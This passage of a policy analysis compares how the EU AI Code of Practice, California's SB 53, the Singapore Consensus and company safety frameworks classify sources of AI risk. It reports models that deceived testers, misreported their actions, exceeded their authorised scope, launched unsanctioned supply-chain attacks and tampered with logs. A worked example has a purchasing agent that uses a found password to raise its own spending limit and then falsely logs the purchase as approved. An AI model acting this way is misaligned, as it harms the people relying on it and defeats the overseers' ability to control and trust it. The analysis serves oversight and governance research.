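Model A ranks above model B if only behaviour counts, but below it if capability has equal weight. Neither ranking is the correct one. If anyone can download a model and remove its refusals, there is a good case for giving capability more weight.

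Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded the answers to questions with no fixed solution. These companies have the two highest scores in the paper's dashboard overview, 73.5 and 67.5, while Mistral has the lowest at 17.9. The graders agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, which makes strong favouritism unlikely. But Emmerson and colleagues admit that their benchmarks cover the four risks unevenly, and because they grouped the tests by risk, their study doesn't show how many of the Code's 37 sources the tests cover.

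*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers examine a system's properties mainly through capability tests, and that these tests may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than it will have in use.

### What companies set limits on

Many large developers publish a safety framework that sets out when they would add safeguards or hold a model back. The table lists frameworks from four signatories and a template that METR wrote for companies that want to follow the Code. The 2025 dates for the companies come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

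| Framework | Date | What its thresholds mainly describe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | capabilities |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025; replaced in February 2026 | capabilities |
| METR, template | 13 August 2025 | capabilities |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | behaviour on benchmarks |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | capabilities |
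| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | capabilities |

xAI's framework is the exception because it put a number on a propensity. It required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise state to be true. The limit is easy to check but very loose, since a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would pass. It also covers only one of the Code's ten propensities, or part of one.

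OpenAI wrote its newer framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with the Code in mind. OpenAI (2026) says it applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, including California's law on frontier AI. Its contents page lists risk tiers for all four of the Code's named risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the tiers describe model capabilities and the oversight each level needs. One cyber tier, for example, covers models that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them.

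Blockport also reports that the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. If OpenAI applied that definition to its EU duties, it would overlook much of what the AI Act covers. For example, a biased model could wrongly reject a million job applicants over a year without killing anyone or damaging property. The definition may be there mainly to meet Californian law, but OpenAI would still need a broader one for the Code.

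METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows more clearly how a company might use all three kinds of source. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and warns that it may not fully follow the Code. In the template, the developer considers capabilities, propensities and affordances when it chooses which risks to analyse, but defines its tiers by capability.

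One tier concerns loss of control through automated AI research. A model reaches it if it can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. Current models do much better on METR's software tasks than on OpenAI's real research tasks, so whether a model has reached the tier may depend on which tasks evaluators use.

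Another tier covers models that could sabotage critical work inside an AI company. The tier is defined by the model's capabilities, while its safeguards address propensities and affordances. The company should avoid training that rewards sabotage, keep the model's written reasoning open to monitoring, and give agents only the permissions they need. These steps are sensible, but the tier doesn't specify how often a model would have to attempt sabotage before the company stopped using it.

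The template's lists of sources also omit some of the Code's entries, including lawlessness and the ability to evade human oversight. A signatory that copied the lists would have to add the missing entries.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can stop a release because of a model's tendencies even if its published thresholds concern capabilities. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The accounts below come largely from a Wall Street Journal report and an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

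Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests, and in some of them didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

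Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is done. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to persist through obstacles and still stay within its limits. A company that measured only task success might have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

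The planned release also affected the decision. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The company had intended to put this one into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where a tendency to go beyond what it was permitted to do would have affected far more people than it did in the laboratory.

None of these accounts gives the rate of either behaviour, the number of tests, or the level OpenAI would have accepted. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* includes figures from the UK AI Security Institute, but only for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released. In simulated cybersecurity tests, that model completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach their targets through software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra sometimes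 reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway.

The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have suspected a simulation, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how customers' agents behave. The figure still makes the later decision harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than its predecessor, or OpenAI may have raised its standards after the summer's incidents. A published limit would have helped outsiders tell which explanation is right.

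According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for future versions of GPT-6. After that training, the company would need to repeat other tests as well as the ones GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

### What can outsiders tell?

A provider may have tested for a source of risk without saying so publicly. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the Code's Model Reports to system cards, the documents that many providers publish with a new model. But the full Model Reports go to the AI Office, and outsiders see a summary at most. If a system card doesn't mention collusion, the provider may have overlooked it, decided that it was irrelevant, or tested for it and told only the AI Office.

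Independent assessments have the same limitation because they rely mostly on public documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matched statements from over a dozen companies to measures in the Code's third draft. The paper states that these matches do not indicate whether the companies comply with the law. A match shows that a company has described a practice but does not show how well the company carries it out.

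*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) goes further by grading the quality of what companies publish. One developer scored 14% for risk modelling. It had a method for rating the likelihood, severity and observability of harm, but the assessors could not tell how it reached its ratings. They wanted pathways to harm broken into separate, measurable steps. This is a fair criticism of the published framework, though the company could have a better method in private.

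External evaluators can learn more with enough access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what the Code expects signatories to provide, including time, computing power, and access to a model's internal activity and written reasoning. Access to internal activity matters most when a behaviour is rare or when a model may have recognised that it was being tested.

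The AI Office is in the best position to find out what providers have left untested. By October 2026, the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers about safety and security, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hadn't named the companies, and a request for information does not imply that a company has broken the rules.

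Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it, so the lack of a report doesn't by itself prove a breach.

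Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams could see which tests a company had never run. An easier step would be for each signatory to publish the Code's 37 entries and mark each one as tested, considered but not tested, or judged irrelevant. The list would show outsiders where to ask questions without revealing dangerous details.

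## How do other official assessments divide the causes of AI risk?

This section compares the Code with six schemes that governments and international groups of experts have used to sort the dangers of advanced AI: those in an international scientific report, American guidance, Chinese guidance, the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a research agenda from Singapore, and a Californian law. None of them has the Code's three lists, mainly because they serve different purposes.

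### The six schemes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives governments a summary of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. The countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, UK, commissioned the series. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers to the report, but independent experts decided its content.

Other official assessments sort risks by how the harm comes about. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists three categories: malicious use, where someone intends harm; malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended limits; and systemic risks, broader harms to society from widespread use. The first two resemble misuse by a person and misbehaviour by a model, the two routes to harm in Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper.

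The third category, "systemic risks", could easily confuse readers of the Code because the term means something else in EU law. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as the report's examples. The Code's four named systemic risks all fall under the other two categories. Weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation come under malicious use, and loss of control comes under malfunctions. A company that announces it has assessed "systemic risk" could therefore mean either of two sets of risks that barely overlap.

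The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes 12 risks in its profile of generative AI, AI 600-1, published in July 2024. Most are kinds of harm or failure, such as loss of privacy and harmful bias. One is "confabulation", the word the Code's first draft also used for hallucination. NIST treats it as a risk in itself, whereas the Code treats it as a possible source of risk. NIST's later draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, concentrates on what malicious people could do with a capable model, so it is much less useful for understanding models that misbehave unprompted.

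China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, separates risks inherent in the technology, risks from its applications, and knock-on effects on society. The groups differ roughly in how directly the risks stem from the model. For example, unreliable output belongs to the first group and job losses to the third.

The UK AI Security Institute organises its research by subject, such as cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, and the control of autonomous systems. Its December 2025 trend report is more useful for tracking how fast abilities are growing than for classifying the causes of risk. In their statement on the final Code, included in the European Commission's text of the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs praised the Institute's recruitment of technical experts and noted that it has no regulation to enforce.

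*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda from a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides research by the stage at which people can act: assessing a risk, developing a system, controlling it in use, or preparing society for failures. Within risk assessment, it separates dangerous capabilities from the propensity to use them, as Shevlane and colleagues did. It also treats evidence about loss of control as specific to the model, scaffold, environment, task and budget, a list that covers much of what the Code calls affordances. A companion report covers AI agents.

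California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the only one of the six that is a law. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage to property, and the model must do one of the following:

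- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber-attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

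| Scheme | What it divides | Are the model's tendencies a cause? | Is the setting the developer's concern? | What follows legally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | sources of risk | yes, in a separate list | yes, as far as foreseeable | signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| International AI Safety Report | routes to harm | partly, under malfunctions | it assigns no duties | nothing |
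| NIST profile and draft misuse guidance | harms and failures; misuse | some appear as risks | yes | nothing directly; voluntary |
| China's Framework 2.0 | technology, applications and knock-on effects | some, among technical risks | yes, shared with others | nothing directly; guidance |
| UK AI Security Institute | subjects of research | yes, in research on control | it studies the setting but assigns no duties | nothing |
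| Singapore Consensus | stages at which people can act | yes | yes, shared with others | nothing |
| California's SB 53 | scale of harm and the model's conduct | through conduct and incident reports | partly | duties that the state can enforce |

### When does a tendency start to matter?

Under the Code, a signatory must consider its model's propensities before anything has gone wrong. California's law mentions propensities less directly. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require a threshold for how often a model misbehaves.

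Earlier versions of the California bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers later folded this into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The EU's drafters also dropped the phrase but kept a list of capabilities under a neutral heading. California's lawmakers instead described things a model might do, each of which requires both an ability and some reason for the model to use it. That reason may be a criminal's request or the model's own tendency, and the definition usually doesn't distinguish between the two.

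Deception is the main exception. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's files. The fourth, which requires no injury or damage, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

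This fourth kind excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That makes sense, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid looking for deception. But the exclusion doesn't cover everything that happens in a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and some tried to tamper with logs. Unless the test was also designed to elicit deception, the exclusion might not apply to them. The developer would still have to decide whether their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

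In the Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann go further than either text by asking researchers to find out how often *and why* models use abilities that undermine human control. Under the Code's description of propensities, a tendency counts whatever its cause. That is enough to identify a risk, but a developer is more likely to fix the problem if it knows why a model evades control.

They also caution that the science of measuring propensities is immature and that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful behaviour. In their example, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive sycophancy, which led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The International AI Safety Report gives a similar warning, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which mentions models that can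 tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. But the report treats this as a problem for safety testing, whereas in the Code the ability to recognise a test is itself a possible source of risk.

### How large must the harm be?

Schemes also treat sycophancy differently because they cover different sizes of harm. Suppose a sycophantic model harmed 10,000 vulnerable users in separate conversations over a year. The International AI Safety Report could count this as a malfunction. Under the Code, a signatory could examine it as a risk to public mental health, with misalignment with human values as one possible source. California's definition would probably exclude it, because no single incident harmed more than 50 people.

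The rule about single incidents also matters for financial losses. If a model stole $200 million from each of ten banks, each theft alone would fall below the threshold, but a coordinated campaign might count as a single $2 billion incident and exceed it. Whether a developer has to plan for this risk could therefore depend on how a court groups the thefts.

With a numerical threshold, a developer can tell more easily whether a scenario counts, and regulators don't have to argue about what a "significant impact" on the market is. But the threshold belongs to a law about catastrophes and is a poor substitute for the EU's definition. The similar definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's governance framework very probably comes from this law.

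### Who answers for the setting?

The Code includes a model's foreseeable uses in its provider's assessment. Singapore's companion report spreads responsibility more widely, among agent developers, deployers, and the cloud platforms that agents run on. This suits agents better in practice because these companies control different things. But each company may assume another has dealt with the problem, especially when none has a legal duty to check.

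California's law does not count harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This protects developers from some responsibility for other companies' products. For example, if a model prepares an invoice correctly and a faulty payment program then sends the money to the wrong account, the model's developer shouldn't have to answer for it. The protection would be weaker if the model had exploited the fault.

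California's law is stricter than the Code about developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The Code covers internal use in the Model Report, where signatories describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This information is easier to overlook there than in a separate report like California's.

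The Code's list of 37 risk sources doesn't include bad incentives inside a company, although the Code has separate commitments on responsibility and a healthy risk culture. Casper and Mindermann point out that when a company discovers worrying behaviour, the danger depends largely on what the company does next. Staff might quickly report the problem to someone who can stop the release, or managers might play it down to meet a deadline. A provider working only from the list could leave its own incentives out of the analysis.

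### An agent that raises its own spending limit

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent is told to buy masks for no more than €5,000. The price has risen to €6,000, and the finance software rejects the order. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file, raises its own spending limit and buys the masks. It then logs the purchase as "approved".

Under the International AI Safety Report's categories, this is a malfunction because nobody intended harm. The table shows how three other schemes divide it further.

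| What contributed | EU Code | Singapore companion report | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could find and use the password | capabilities to use tools and operate autonomously | an agent gaining privileges that its task doesn't need | relevant only if the capability could pose a catastrophic risk |
| It ignored the limit it was given | propensity: misalignment with human intent | behaviour drifting outside authorised limits | evading a user's control, but only if the harm could be catastrophic |
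| The password was within reach | affordance: access to tools | too much access | not a separate cause |
| Nobody had to confirm the new limit | level of human oversight | no human review of an important action | lack of oversight counts only for cyber-attacks and certain crimes |
| It made a false entry in the log | capability to evade oversight; tendency to deceive | unreliable records | deception is reportable only if it is aimed at the model's developer |

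In the last row, the agent deceived the hospital, which is the model's user. California's third kind of conduct includes evading the control of a developer *or user*, but California's rule on reporting deception mentions only the developer. A model could therefore lie to thousands of customers about its purchases without triggering that rule.

Under the Code, the model's provider should have considered this kind of case before release. If the provider could foresee that hospitals would connect the model to finance software, it should have tested the model with equivalent tools, including cases where an order was rejected. The results would inform its assessment of loss of control, which every signatory has to carry out. A €1,000 overspend is unlikely to be a serious incident, but it might count as a near miss if the same behaviour could have caused much greater damage. The provider would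 then have to consider the incident when it next identified risks. The Code does not require the provider to move the password, because that is up to the hospital.

The companion report has more practical advice, and it divides the work:

- **The agent's developer** should limit permissions to the current task, check access before each tool runs, and limit how often the agent can use its tools. The checks make attempts to gain extra privileges easier to notice.
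- **The hospital** should require new authorisation for anything outside the task and keep the agent's access to its computers to a minimum.
- **The cloud platform** should provide an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network.

The agent's developer may be a different company from the model's provider, in which case the provider has done nothing wrong by leaving these steps to someone else. Isolation also has to cover both files and the network. Casper and Mindermann report that, according to Anthropic's work on its coding agent, a compromised agent could otherwise use one to escape the restrictions on the other.

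The companion report describes even more specific guidance from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which recommends that deployers prohibit agents from using administrator privileges. If the hospital's software had enforced that rule, the agent could have tried the password but could not have raised the limit. The rule would not have changed the agent's propensity to ignore its instructions, and the agent might have looked for another way around them.

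California's law would require the model's developer to do very little about this purchase, because the harm is far too small and the developer wasn't the one deceived. The same behaviour would matter much more if the agent controlled a power station, or if the developer used the agent internally and it could change the software that monitors it.

The scheme with the most useful instructions for the hospital therefore has no legal force, and the Californian law barely applies. The Code falls between the two because it requires a company with legal duties to consider why the agent did this, but lets that company decide how to respond to what it finds.

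### What the Code gains and loses

Of the seven schemes, only the Code lists a model's tendencies separately in a text tied to legal duties. To meet its commitments, a signatory has to consider what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, as well as whether its safeguards stop criminals. The Singapore Consensus also covers such behaviour, but its notes for policymakers describe it as "not a policy document", and a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule.

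The Code gives neither a rule for combining its 37 sources of risk nor remedies matched to them. California's law does require a combination, at least for cyber-attacks and crimes, of the conduct, the lack of human oversight and the scale of harm. The companion report pairs each of its hazards with a principle and examples of remedies.

Suppose a new version of the purchasing model ignores its spending limit half as often as the old one but has access to twice as many hospitals' accounts. If each account gives it the same number of chances to overspend, the expected number of overspends is unchanged:

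½ × 2 = 1

The worst case may still be more serious, because one flaw could now affect twice as many hospitals on the same day. The Code requires an estimate of probability and severity, but it doesn't specify whether providers should give more weight to the average or the worst case. Two signatories could therefore reach different but defensible conclusions from the same evidence.

Some of this vagueness is sensible, because a fixed formula would soon be out of date and a provider could design its tests to get the number it wanted. California's requirement that all the conditions be met is clear partly because it leaves so much out. But a few worked examples of how a signatory might weigh a worse tendency against tighter limits on access would make the Code easier to apply consistently.

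The other schemes could supply some of them. Signatories must consider relevant information from initiatives such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for this purpose. They may also be able to rely on international standards where these address the same matters as the Code. The companion report's pairs of hazards and remedies would be a good place to start, although the report describes its findings as exploratory.

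The Code can also affect companies' legal obligations in California. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the Attorney General enforces the law. If a company used the Code's list of propensities to set a limit on, say, deceptive behaviour, and put that limit in its Californian framework, it would be legally bound to keep to it there. This gives companies a reason to write vague limits, but a precise limit could be enforceable in California even though the Code doesn't require one.
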